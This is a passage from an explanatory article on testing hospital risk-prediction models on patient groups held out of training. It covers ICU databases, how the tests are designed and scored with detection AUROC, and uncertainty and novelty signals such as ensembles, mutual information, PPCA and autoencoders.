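# Testing hospital prediction models on patient groups left out of training

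## Why test a hospital model on patients it was never shown?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years or death before leaving hospital. Researchers fit the model to past patients whose outcomes are known, and staff then use it on new patients, who may not resemble the past ones. To test the model on unfamiliar patients, researchers remove a group, such as everyone with epilepsy, from the training data, train the model on the rest, and then run it on the removed group. They want to know whether the model's uncertainty is higher for this held-out group than for ordinary patients.

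Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, count thousands of new models in the medical literature each year and think the vast majority are unfit for clinical use. But some are in daily use. British general practitioners use QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and decide whether to offer statins. Intensive care units use APACHE IV, which estimates a patient's risk of death from the first 24 hours of data, mainly to compare their results fairly. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, describe it as a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the patient's measurements to a probability between 0 and 1.

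Most research on unfamiliar patients uses a model similar to APACHE IV that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) built a typical one in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*. They used 17 clinical variables from adults who had stayed at least 48 hours in intensive care at one Boston hospital. For each variable, they computed six statistics (minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of measurements) over seven periods (the whole series, and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%). This gives 17 × 6 × 7 = 714 numbers per stay, which the model uses to estimate the risk of death. Of the 21,139 stays, 13.23% ended in death.

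### Three ways the patients can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the patients a model learned from and the patients it is used on. Patients from the same population as the training data are called in-distribution, and those from a different population are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Meijerink and colleagues designed their tests with three hospital events in mind.

A hospital may start treating patients with a disease that was absent from the model's training data. The disease may be new to medicine, as COVID-19 was, or new only to the ward, because a change of protocol now sends such patients there. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, studied how the pandemic affected a widely used system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Alerts jumped after the pandemic began, even though hospitals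 had cancelled elective surgery and had fewer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The extra alerts were not necessarily false, since many of the new patients were very ill, but staff had no easy way to tell which alerts still meant the same thing as before.

A referral pathway can also change. Suppose that patients recovering from a certain operation used to go to an ordinary ward and now go to intensive care. The operation and the people having it are the same as before, but these patients were absent from the training data of a model built on earlier intensive care records. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* also points out that a model's inputs may encode referral pathways and local treatment decisions rather than the underlying disease. A model that relies on such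 inputs can get worse when the pathway changes, even if patients' illnesses stay the same.

A hospital may also start to see patients from a population missing from the model's training data. Meijerink and colleagues mention ethnic minorities and gender in this context. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) gives the example of a model developed mostly on young people, which might not be fully reliable for the elderly.

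Hospitals do go through changes like these. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) compared groups among 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicted death within two weeks. They detected shifts for patients who came from nursing homes or other acute care centers, and for patients under 65, where the shift grew as age fell. They found none between men and women. They detected a shift from COVID-19 in April 2020, during the first wave, but not over the pandemic period as a whole. So an administrative change may show up more clearly in the data than one that looks enormous from outside the hospital.

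In all three events the patients change. Something else can change as well, namely what a given record implies about the patient's chances, and it helps to keep the two apart. Write *x* for a patient's recorded features and *y* for the outcome. The joint distribution of the two splits into a product:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) describes who the patients are, and p(y | x) describes how likely a patient with a given record is to die.

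In an invented example, a quarter of a unit's patients come for planned surgery and 4% of them die, while 16% of the other patients die. The overall death rate is 13%. A new referral rule then raises the planned share to half, and the death rate falls to 10%. The risk within each group hasn't changed, so a model that predicted both risks correctly still does. Only p(x) has changed. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives an example of a change in p(y | x). A model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before there were vaccines would dangerously overestimate the risk once most people were vaccinated, because a patient with the same scan and blood results would be less likely to die. If the model's inputs don't include vaccination, no signal computed from those inputs can reveal the problem, because they look the same as before.

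A change in p(x) is called covariate shift. Strict definitions add that p(y | x) must stay the same. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, drop that condition and count any difference in p(x), which suits hospitals better because a new disease usually changes both p(x) and p(y | x). It brings unusual combinations of symptoms, and it may also make a familiar oxygen reading more dangerous. A model can also fail when the strict condition holds. If the planned-surgery patients in the example had been missing from training altogether, the true link between their records and their deaths could be stable and the model could still get it wrong, because it had no data to learn it from.

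### What a risk of 13% leaves out

A predicted probability already expresses some uncertainty about what will happen to a patient. Riley and colleagues describe how a doctor might explain a five-year risk of death of 0.3 to a patient: of 100 people with the same characteristics, we would expect 30 to die within five years, but nobody can tell whether this patient will be among them. A risk of 13% means the same, with 13 in place of 30.

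A doctor could see the same 13% risk of death on the screen whether the training data held many similar patients or none. If it held 1,000 similar patients and 130 of them died, standard statistics put the true risk for such patients between about 11% and 15%. If it held 15, of whom two died, the best guess is again 13%, but the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. If it held none, the model will still return a number, and that number may well be 13%, which is also what it would return if it ignored the patient's record and quoted the average death rate for everybody.

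(Real models do not look up similar patients and count the deaths. With 714 features, no two patients match. The model fits one formula to everybody and applies it to whoever comes next, which is why it can produce an answer where there are no similar patients at all.)

A prediction about a patient can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome, or at least from whatever the recorded features leave undetermined. Even with 1,000 similar patients on file, it is unclear whether a new patient will live. More such patients would not help, though a better blood test might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so it is large with 15 similar patients and small with 1,000. A risk score reflects the aleatoric uncertainty. Meijerink and colleagues observe that it does not necessarily capture the epistemic uncertainty, and that developers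 often do not address this problem.

A few tools report how uncertain their predictions are. CRASH, a model for traumatic brain injury, gives an interval with its estimate, though IMPACT, another model for the same injury, does not. For one hypothetical 54-year-old in Riley and colleagues' article, CRASH estimates the risk of death or severe disability within six months at 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. Even the lower end of that interval is a high risk, so the imprecision hardly matters. If the interval ran from 0.081 to 0.891, Riley and colleagues say, one might doubt that the model was precise enough to guide a decision.

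Riley and colleagues also expect risk estimates to be more uncertain for people whom the training data represented poorly. Researchers can check this by testing a model on groups left out of its training. Ulmer and colleagues, for example, say that if a model was trained before the COVID-19 outbreak, its predictions should be less certain for COVID-19 patients, so that it does not mislead doctors and nurses. Researchers compute a number from the model's outputs, called its predictive uncertainty, and hope it is higher for unfamiliar patients than for ordinary ones. If it is, software could attach a warning to the risk score or withhold the score.

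Training adjusts a model's formula until its predicted risks fit the patients in the data. It doesn't directly constrain what the formula returns for a kind of patient who wasn't in the data, so the predicted risk for such a patient could be extreme and look confident, or it could be cautious. Someone has to test the model on these patients to find out.

### Why the usual test cannot check this

Researchers usually test a prediction model by splitting patients at random, training on most of them and testing on the rest. Meijerink and colleagues, following an earlier benchmark, trained on 14,681 stays and tested on 3,236. This kind of test shows whether the model ranks patients well by risk. It also shows whether the model's predictions are better where its uncertainty is lower, which is one of the things Meijerink and colleagues want from an uncertainty estimate.

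A randomly selected test set cannot show how a model handles unfamiliar patients, because its patients come from the same distribution as the training patients. If the unit never treated a disease, the disease is absent from the test set too. If it treated 30 cases, about 21 land in the training set, so those cases are no longer new to the model. Only four or five land among the 3,236 test stays, far too few to noticeably change the average. Azizmalayeri and colleagues criticize developers more generally for evaluating models mostly on data from the training distribution, which doesn't guarantee performance on other patients.

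Splitting by date is an improvement. Subasri and colleagues trained and validated their Toronto model on patients from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on patients from 2019 and 2020, so that the test could include real changes. But researchers can't choose which changes those years bring, and the changes are mixed together. Patients also aren't labelled as familiar or unfamiliar, so it is hard to tell whether the model's uncertainty rose for the unfamiliar ones.

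When testing models that predict death, Ulmer and colleagues reject a method used in image recognition. In that method, researchers train a model to recognize handwritten digits, show it photographs of clothing, and check whether its uncertainty rises. They need almost no labeling because every photograph is clearly unfamiliar. A shirt is unfamiliar to a digit model because it belongs to none of the model's classes, whereas a patient with a new disease still either dies or survives. Patient records are also tables with fixed columns, so researchers can't use something as different as a shirt as input. An unfamiliar patient has values in the same columns as everyone else, and very often each value is unremarkable on its own. Meijerink and colleagues expect new patient groups to appear as novel combinations of features.

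Researchers can obtain unfamiliar records for testing in three ways. The first is to corrupt real records, for instance by multiplying one feature by 10 or by 1,000. This imitates a faulty sensor or a typing error well enough, but it imitates a new kind of patient poorly, and Ulmer and colleagues argue that success on artificial corruptions would not guarantee success in a real hospital. The second is to use patients from a different database. Azizmalayeri and colleagues call these patients far out-of-distribution (far-OOD) and expect them to be easier to detect, since their hospitals may treat and measure patients differently and the patients themselves may differ too. The third is to hold out a group from the same database. These near-OOD patients are unfamiliar, but their records come from the same kind of system as the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*,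 Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) concentrate on near-OOD patients because they consider them more relevant to practice and harder to detect.

### Where the patients come from

Such testing requires detailed patient records, which hospitals seldom share with researchers. Intensive care is an exception, and most of the tests use one or more of three intensive care databases.

MIMIC holds records from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports that version III covers 38,597 adult patients admitted between 2001 and 2012. The larger version IV covers 94,458 intensive care stays, according to *M3*, an article on software for querying it.

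The eICU database, which Pollard and colleagues describe, covers 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The Boston hospital does not belong to the program that supplied the eICU data, so researchers can train a model on either the Boston or the eICU database and use the other as a source of far-OOD patients.

The Amsterdam database comes from the intensive care department of Amsterdam UMC, a Dutch university hospital. Its newest version covers 78,000 admissions of 65,000 patients between 2003 and 2023 (Elbers, 2026, *AmsterdamUMCdb*). Zadorozhny and colleagues worked with data from this department and could add confirmed and suspected COVID-19 patients from the same unit, so they tested on a disease that was actually new, unlike in most such tests.

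## How is a held-out group test built and scored?

For example, in the Boston cohort that Meijerink and colleagues used, 965 of the 21,139 intensive care stays have a diagnosis code for epilepsy or convulsions. To hold these patients out, researchers set those stays aside and build the model from the other 20,174.

### The procedure

The researchers first split the 20,174 remaining stays at random. With the 70/15/15 split that Ulmer and colleagues use, about 14,122 stays go to training, 3,026 to validation and 3,026 to an ordinary test set. Epilepsy patients have to be absent from all three. If the ordinary test set included them, comparing it with the epilepsy group would partly compare epilepsy patients with each other. Leaving them in the validation data is a less obvious mistake, but it would let them influence the model. Ulmer and colleagues stop training when the validation error has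 not fallen for three rounds, and they also use the validation data to adjust the predicted probabilities of one of their models.

A group can still influence a model even after its patients are carefully removed from the training data. Ulmer and colleagues list one set of design choices (number of layers, learning rate and so on) for each database, rather than one for each held-out group, so patients they later held out probably influenced those choices. The effect is likely small.

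Next the researchers train the model to predict an outcome, usually death in hospital, and check that it predicts reasonably well on the ordinary test set. They measure this with the prediction AUROC, the chance that the model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived. Seven of the eight models in Ulmer and colleagues' tests scored between 0.82 and 0.85. The eighth, a network trained by a method called Bayes-by-Backprop, scored only 0.63 on the Boston data and 0.61 on eICU. Its uncertainty rose for corrupted records, unlike that of most other models, but Ulmer and colleagues suspect that it had fitted the data badly.

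The researchers then run the model on the 965 epilepsy stays and the 3,026 ordinary ones, and record for each stay a number that should be higher for unfamiliar patients. This number may be the model's predictive uncertainty or a novelty score, which measures how much a record differs from the training data, regardless of the predicted outcome. The next section explains how researchers compute both. The comparison does not take into account whether the patients lived or died.

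As a further check, Meijerink and colleagues use the outcomes to compute the prediction AUROC on the held-out group, because the model's low uncertainty arguably does not matter if it still predicts deaths well for these patients.

### Counting pairs

To compare the two sets of scores, researchers usually reduce them to a single number, the detection AUROC. It is easy to work out by hand for a small example. Suppose five ordinary patients have uncertainty scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60, and four held-out patients have scores of 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70. Pair every held-out patient with every ordinary patient, which makes 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and count the pairs in which the held-out patient has the higher score:

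- 0.15 is higher than one ordinary score (0.10).
- 0.35 is higher than three.
- 0.50 is higher than four.
- 0.70 is higher than all five.

That makes 1 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 13 pairs out of 20, so the detection AUROC is 0.65. In general, with *m* held-out patients whose scores are *h* and *n* ordinary patients whose scores are *o*,

detection AUROC = (number of pairs with h > o + ½ × number of ties) / (m × n)

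In the epilepsy example a computer would compare 965 × 3,026 pairs, or about 2.9 million.

The name, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", comes from a second way of calculating the same figure. This method flags every patient who scores at or above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.50 flags two of the four held-out patients and one of the five ordinary ones. The curve plots the share of held-out patients flagged against the share of ordinary patients flagged as the threshold is lowered step by step, and the area under it is again 0.65.

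A detection AUROC of 1 means that every held-out patient got a higher uncertainty score than every ordinary patient, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. Values below 0.5 also occur, and mean that the model tends to give held-out patients lower uncertainty scores than ordinary patients. This is worse than having no signal if doctors take low uncertainty as reassurance.

Detection AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every ordinary patient scored 0.010 and every held-out patient scored 0.011, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, even though the difference is too small for a doctor to notice. A high value therefore shows that a useful threshold exists, but doesn't identify it.

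For this reason, Azizmalayeri and colleagues also report the false positive rate at 95% detection. They set the threshold low enough to flag 95% of the held-out patients, then count what share of the ordinary patients it also flags. In the small example, flagging at least 95% of four people means flagging all four. The threshold has to drop to 0.15, which also flags four of the five ordinary patients, a false positive rate of 80%. Guessing would give 95%. Although the detection AUROC in this example is 0.65, catching nearly all of the held-out patients means flagging most of the ordinary ones too.

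Detection AUROC and false positive rate usually agree, but not always. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained a network on the Boston data and used eICU patients as the unfamiliar group. Two of their signals had an AUROC of about 0.80, but their false positive rates were 60% and 82%. They call the first signal definitely better at this threshold. That seems too strong, since the two rates varied by about 29 and 17 points over five runs.

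Neither measure depends on the mix of patients in the test, so adding ten times as many held-out patients with the same spread of scores would leave both unchanged. Precision, the share of flagged patients who really are unfamiliar, does depend on the mix. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on uncertainty in neural networks, recommends a measure based on precision for settings where unfamiliar cases are rare. In a held-out group test, however, the mix is just a result of how the test was built. If researchers hold out all 18,299 emergency stays in the Boston cohort, the ordinary test set has only about 426 planned stays, and flagging patients at random would be right 98% of the time. If they hold out the 319 stays with a pancreatic disorder instead, random flagging would be right about 9% of the time. Precision on these test sets is a poor guide to precision in use, because no ward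 would have either mix for long.

Researchers repeat the whole procedure several times because neural networks start from random weights, so two trained on the same data can differ. Ulmer et al. and Zadorozhny et al. both average over five runs. Results can vary widely between runs. For example, one novelty score that Azizmalayeri et al. tested on patients from unfamiliar care units had an average detection AUROC of 0.79 ± 0.13.

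### From a hospital event to a group

Meijerink and colleagues match each kind of hospital change to a field in the database. For a new disease, they hold out everyone with a given diagnosis code from ICD-9, an international catalogue of diseases. The five conditions they use range in size from acute kidney failure (4,275 stays) to pancreatic disorders other than diabetes (319 stays). For a population missing from the training data, they hold out one sex or one of four ethnic groups. For a new referral route, they hold out either emergency and urgent admissions or elective (planned) ones.

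Later studies used the same scheme with different groups. Ulmer and colleagues chose theirs with help from medical professionals and added newborns. Azizmalayeri and colleagues divided patients by age and by the intensive care unit that first admitted them.

A group is only worth holding out if its records differ from everyone else's. Ulmer and colleagues check this for each feature with Welch's t-test, which measures whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, and they report the percentage of features that differ at p < 0.01. Chance alone would produce about 1%. In the Boston data, the percentage ranges from 30% for men to 70% for newborns. These percentages are hard to compare between groups because the test detects smaller differences in larger groups. A high percentage also doesn't guarantee that a model's uncertainty will rise, and a later section explains why.

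### The Amsterdam guidelines

Zadorozhny and colleagues turned this kind of testing into general guidelines and tried them on Amsterdam intensive care records. They start from the fact that any clinical dataset has entry rules, called inclusion and exclusion criteria. Theirs was for a model that predicts whether a patient leaving intensive care will die or return there within seven days. The training data hold each patient's last day in the unit, since that is when doctors are considering discharge. A patient on a ventilator who is days away from leaving should not get a prediction at all, but nothing prevents a busy hospital from running the model on that patient anyway. Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend tests with three types of group:

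- **Static criteria** concern traits that stay the same throughout a stay, such as age or race.
- **Dynamic criteria** concern a patient's current state, such as treatment or closeness to discharge. Someone may be ineligible on Monday and eligible on Thursday.
- **New disease** covers a new infection, or any diagnosis that the training data barely contain.

The paper's own demonstration has no static group. Its dynamic groups were patients on a ventilator (15,374 daily records), patients on continuous blood filtration for kidney failure (1,610), patients on one of two heart and blood pressure drugs, and patients who died in the unit or moved to another hospital. The unit's COVID-19 patients, 130 confirmed and 140 suspected, served as the new-disease group. Their records came through a separate national COVID-19 collection, so they might differ from the training data for reasons other than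 the disease.

Another of their dynamic tests is unusually well designed. They group daily records by the number of days left before discharge. Groups further from discharge should look less like the training data, so a sound novelty score should rise steadily from group to group. A steady rise is less likely to happen by chance than a single high score. Some of the patients in these groups are also in the training data, but the groups use records from earlier days, when those patients were sicker. The test therefore checks whether the score detects an unfamiliar condition rather than an unfamiliar person.

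The guidelines describe two sources of unfamiliar patients. Researchers can use people whom the entry rules already excluded, which lets them train one model, score every excluded group with it, and lose no training data. If there are too few excluded patients, researchers can withhold eligible ones, as in the epilepsy example, but they must then retrain the model for each group. Testing on excluded patients shows what happens when staff use a model outside its intended scope, while withholding eligible patients shows what happens when the patients within that scope change, which is closer to what most people mean by distribution shift.

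Ulmer and colleagues include a test on newborns, but their Boston cohort contains only adults. The newborns must therefore come from outside the cohort, and holding them out removes nobody from training. Their heart and breathing rates should be unusual compared with adult data, and they differ on more features than any other group tested, so this test is easier than the others.

Zadorozhny and colleagues also want researchers to check why a score rose. One way is to split patients by a single feature, such as heart rate, train on one group, and then apply SHAP, which divides a score among the input features. Heart rate should account for much of the score. Another way is to have doctors review the ordinary patients with the highest scores and judge whether they really are unusual.

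### Four designs side by side

Most of the evidence in the following sections comes from four studies. Each study also runs or discusses tests other than those on held-out groups, such as tests on corrupted records or a second database. The table leaves these out.

| Study | Data and cohort | Outcome predicted | Groups | Signals tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meijerink and colleagues | MIMIC-III: 21,139 stays | Death in hospital, from the first 48 hours | Five diagnoses, four ethnic groups, two sexes, two admission types | Uncertainty from three methods that combine several predictions; one novelty score |
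| Ulmer and colleagues | MIMIC-III: 21,139 stays; eICU: 38,072 stays | Same | Four diagnoses, two ethnic groups, two sexes, two admission types; newborns (MIMIC-III only) | Uncertainty from eight prediction models; two novelty scores |
| Zadorozhny and colleagues | Amsterdam: 58,142 daily records of 15,753 patients | Death or return to intensive care within seven days of discharge | Days before discharge, destination, devices, drugs, COVID-19 | Six novelty scores |
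| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | MIMIC-IV: 18,180 patients; eICU: 54,826 patients | Death in hospital, from the first 48 hours | Age and sex (both databases); ethnicity (eICU); admission type and first care unit (MIMIC-IV) | Seven novelty scores trained on the records alone; 17 signals taken from a trained prediction model, each on three types of network |

Only two of the four studies, by Meijerink and colleagues and by Ulmer and colleagues, test whether a prediction model's own uncertainty rises for patients with a diagnosis left out of training. Zadorozhny and colleagues deliberately excluded predictive uncertainty because it had performed poorly in the earlier work, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues held out no diagnoses. The four studies are not fully independent, since Giovanni Cinà is an author of all of them and three came from the Amsterdam company Pacmed.

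Two studies of the same database may cover different patients. Ulmer and colleagues studied adults from eICU who had stayed at least 48 hours, as did Azizmalayeri and colleagues, yet 12.53% of the first cohort died and only 6.77% of the second. One difference is that Ulmer and colleagues filled in missing measurements with averages, whereas Azizmalayeri and colleagues dropped patients with missing values, which may remove some patients who would have looked unusual.

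### What else changes when a group leaves

Removing a group can also leave much less data for training. Emergency and urgent admissions make up 86.57% of the Boston cohort, so removing them leaves 2,840 planned stays, only 3.4% of which ended in death. After the usual split, the model trains on about 2,000 stays with fewer than 70 deaths, compared with about 14,800 stays and nearly 2,000 deaths for the full cohort. If this model does badly on emergency patients, or its uncertainty is high for them, the cause could be that they differ from the patients in training or that the training set was so small. Researchers could separate the two causes by training another model on 2,840 stays drawn at random from the whole cohort, ideally with the same number of deaths.

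The amount of training data removed also varies between databases. Holding out emergency and urgent admissions removes most of the data in the other database but almost none in Ulmer and colleagues' eICU cohort, where the group with that name makes up just 2.79% of stays.

Groups defined by diagnosis raise a problem of timing. Meijerink and colleagues note that diagnosis codes date from the end of the hospital stay, while the model uses only the first 48 hours in intensive care. A patient whose kidneys failed on the tenth day belongs to the kidney failure group, even if the early record contained no sign of it. Such patients lower the group's detection AUROC, even when a signal works well on the others. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of the group looked entirely ordinary in the first 48 hours, so that no signal could do better than 0.5 on them. If a signal has an AUROC of 0.80 on the rest,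 its AUROC for the whole group would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68.

Most intensive care patients have more than one diagnosis. Someone with an underactive thyroid who arrives with pneumonia goes into the held-out thyroid group, although the model has trained on plenty of pneumonia patients and the thyroid condition may have little effect on the first two days. Kidney failure and complicated hypertension often occur together, so holding out patients with one also removes some patients with the other from training, while patients with related kidney problems remain in the training data. A group held out this way therefore only weakly resembles patients who come to hospital because of a new disease.

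The same patient can appear in both the training data and the held-out group, because some patients have more than one stay. The Boston cohort has 21,139 stays from 18,094 patients. If a patient came once for planned surgery and once as an emergency, a split by admission type puts one stay in training and the other in the held-out group. Assigning all of a patient's stays to the same set would prevent this.

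The difficulty of the test also depends on whether the model's inputs reveal the trait that defines the group. Ulmer and colleagues used 14 clinical measurements, such as blood pressure and temperature. Neither sex nor ethnicity was among them, so a signal could pick out these groups only through physical differences that show up in the measurements. Zadorozhny and colleagues point out that none of their inputs directly recorded whether a patient was on a ventilator. But the inputs did include tidal volume, the amount of air moved with each breath, which in intensive care is usually a ventilator reading, so the test is easier than it sounds.

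Some groups are too small to support any conclusion. For example, only four of the Amsterdam patients died in the unit and had an autopsy. With four held-out patients and a few thousand ordinary ones, a signal no better than chance would often score anywhere between 0.22 and 0.78. For the 130 confirmed COVID-19 patients, the same range is roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Averaging over five runs does not narrow the range for the smaller group, because every run scores the same four patients.

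Finally, researchers have to decide which group to treat as familiar. Azizmalayeri and colleagues warn about models trained on younger patients and used on elderly ones, but in their own test they train on patients over 70 and treat everyone younger as unfamiliar. For ethnicity in eICU, they tried two versions, and the better of two detection methods depended on which group was familiar. With white patients as the familiar group, one novelty score had a detection AUROC of 0.61, and a simple signal based on the network's predicted probability had 0.47. With African American patients as the familiar group, the novelty score fell to 0.48 and the simple signal rose to 0.57.

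A signal can behave like this without responding to unfamiliarity. Suppose a score is always higher for sicker patients, whatever the training data. If one group is somewhat sicker than the other, the score might reach 0.57 when that group is held out, and it would then fall to 0.43 when the two groups are swapped. (The swap in eICU is not an exact mirror image, because each version counts everyone outside the familiar group as unfamiliar.) A signal that does respond to unfamiliarity should be above 0.5 in both directions, so if only one side is held out, a difference in illness can look like a successful warning.

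## Which signals are supposed to rise for an unfamiliar patient?

Researchers compute these signals from the predicted risk of death, the patient's record, or the intermediate values a neural network produces when it calculates the risk from the record.

### Uncertainty from the predicted risk

The simplest signals need only one number, the predicted risk *p*. They treat a risk near 0 or 1 as certain and a risk near 0.5 as uncertain. One of them takes the maximum predicted probability, which is the probability of the likelier outcome, and subtracts it from 1:

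1 − max(p, 1 − p)

Another is entropy, a measure from information theory:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits when the risk is 0 or 1, about 0.56 at a risk of 13%, and 1 at a risk of 0.5, which is its maximum. High entropy therefore means high uncertainty. (The appendix by Ulmer and colleagues describes it the other way round, and so do Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*. This looks like a slip in the wording, because the plots in *Know Your Limits* show high entropy as uncertainty.)

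With only two outcomes, both signals depend only on how far the predicted risk is from 0.5, so they rank patients identically and have the same detection AUROC. They also come close to ranking patients by how ill they are. About 13% of the Boston patients die, so most predicted risks are below 0.5, where entropy rises with risk. A group sicker than average would score high even if the training data contained thousands of such patients.

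Meijerink and colleagues changed this relationship by giving deaths extra weight in training. If the weights fully balance deaths against survivals, a patient with the average risk of 13% gets a predicted probability of death of about 0.5, where entropy is highest, and predictions for the sickest patients now count as certain.

Neither signal separates chance in the outcome from a lack of data. To separate them, researchers obtain several predictions for the same patient from models that all fit the training data. Where there are many similar patients, the data force these models to give similar risks. Where there are none, the models can differ. There are several ways to produce them:

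- A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Meijerink and colleagues used five.
- A bootstrapped ensemble trains each model on a different random resample of the patients. Logistic regression needs this, because it reaches the same formula from any starting point.
- An anchored ensemble pulls each network's weights toward its own random values during training, which keeps the networks more varied.
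- Monte Carlo dropout uses one network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and this method leaves it on at prediction time, so that repeated passes give different risks. Meijerink and colleagues ran 100 passes per patient.
- Bayes-by-Backprop learns a range of plausible values for each weight and draws a new set of weights for each pass.

A deep ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation and storage as one network. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report that networks beyond the fifth add little. Dropout needs less computation and storage, but it tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data. They attribute this to dropout producing only variations on one solution, while separately trained networks arrive at quite different ones. For hospital models of this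 size, the extra computation and storage hardly matter, since Ulmer and colleagues trained all of theirs on ordinary processors.

### One patient, five models

Suppose *K* models give a patient the risks p₁ to p_K, with average p̄. Researchers summarize them in three main ways:

- predictive entropy = H(p̄)
- spread = √[(1/K) × Σ (p_k − p̄)²]
- mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/K) × Σ H(p_k)

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the models' average predicted risk. The spread is the standard deviation of their predicted risks. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the models' individual predictions, which leaves the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the models.

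Here is how the three measures behave for one patient in two invented cases:

| Case | Five predicted risks | Average risk | Predictive entropy | Spread | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All near 0.5 | 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Split | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

Predictive entropy is almost the same in both cases, but mutual information is not. In the split case, each model is fairly certain on its own, with an entropy of 0.47, so mutual information is 0.98 − 0.47 = 0.51. When all five risks are near 0.5, each model's entropy is about 1, so mutual information is almost zero.

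Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compare the first kind of uncertainty to a coin toss, where 50% is the best prediction however much data there is. They interpret mutual information as how much we would learn about the model's weights from seeing the outcome. If the five models are split and the patient dies, the death is evidence against the three that predicted a risk of 0.1, but if all five predicted about 0.5, it favors none of them. Smith and Gal also show that the variance, the square of the spread, approximates mutual information, so spread and mutual information usually behave alike.

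Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. Suppose all five models give an unfamiliar patient a risk of 0.05. Predictive entropy is then 0.29, about half that of a patient with a risk of 0.13, and mutual information is zero. Nothing computed from those five numbers could show that the patient is unfamiliar. These signals work only if a lack of data makes the models disagree or moves their average toward 0.5. A later section explains why this often doesn't happen.

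Mutual information also has critics. If the split risks were 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7 instead, a doctor would still call that a serious disagreement, and the spread would only halve, but mutual information would fall from 0.51 to 0.11. Gillis and Trappenberg make the general point that mutual information stays low when the models differ but none of them is confident. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) goes further and questions whether total uncertainty is the sum of two parts at all. In the hospital tests, mutual information is best read as a measure of disagreement, which may or may not reflect a lack of data.

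### Novelty scores from the record

Researchers compute a novelty score without using the prediction. They fit a second model to the training patients' records, leaving out the outcomes, and measure how poorly a new record fits that model. Detecting unusual combinations of ordinary values is the hard part.

Urea and creatinine are blood tests that both tend to rise when the kidneys fail. In an invented example, each is scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. One patient is at +2 on both tests, and another is at +2 on urea and −2 on creatinine. The two patients are equally unusual on each test alone. But if the score takes the correlation into account, the squared distance from the average patient is 4.2 for the first and 80 for the second.

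Probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA) extends this calculation to hundreds of features. It assumes that the records follow a bell-shaped distribution with average μ and covariance C, where C describes how the features vary together. Apart from a constant, the novelty score is the negative log of the record's probability density:

novelty = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

Ulmer and colleagues used 588 features, so C has about 173,000 distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from some 14,000 stays. PPCA therefore assumes that a few hidden factors explain how the features vary together and treats the rest as noise, which gives C = WWᵀ + σ²I. Ulmer and colleagues used 15 factors, so W has about 8,800 entries.

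An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record and then tries to restore it. Ulmer and colleagues compressed the 588 numbers to 15. The novelty score is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original record x and the restored version x̂:

novelty = ‖x − x̂‖²

An autoencoder learns to restore records like those in training, so it should restore an unusual record less accurately. Meijerink and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which compresses each record to a probability distribution over a few values instead of to fixed values. Autoencoders can follow curved relationships that PPCA cannot, and the features with the largest errors show why a patient scored high. But reconstruction error can miss extreme values. In the blood test example, a simple linear autoencoder that compresses the two results to one number would perfectly restore a patient at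 +10 on both and give a novelty score of zero, while PPCA would give the same patient a squared distance of 105.

A normalizing flow is a neural network *f* that reshapes the cloud of training records into a standard bell-shaped distribution through a series of reversible steps. The density of a record is then

log p(x) = log N(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where N is the density of the standard distribution and the last term corrects for how much *f* stretches or squeezes the space around x. The novelty score is −log p(x). A flow can fit far more complicated shapes than PPCA can, but it has many more weights to learn from the same patients.

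Local outlier factor (LOF) fits no distribution. It finds a patient's nearest neighbors in the training data, five of them in the tests by Zadorozhny and colleagues, and compares how crowded the space is around each:

LOF = average local density of the neighbors ÷ local density of the patient

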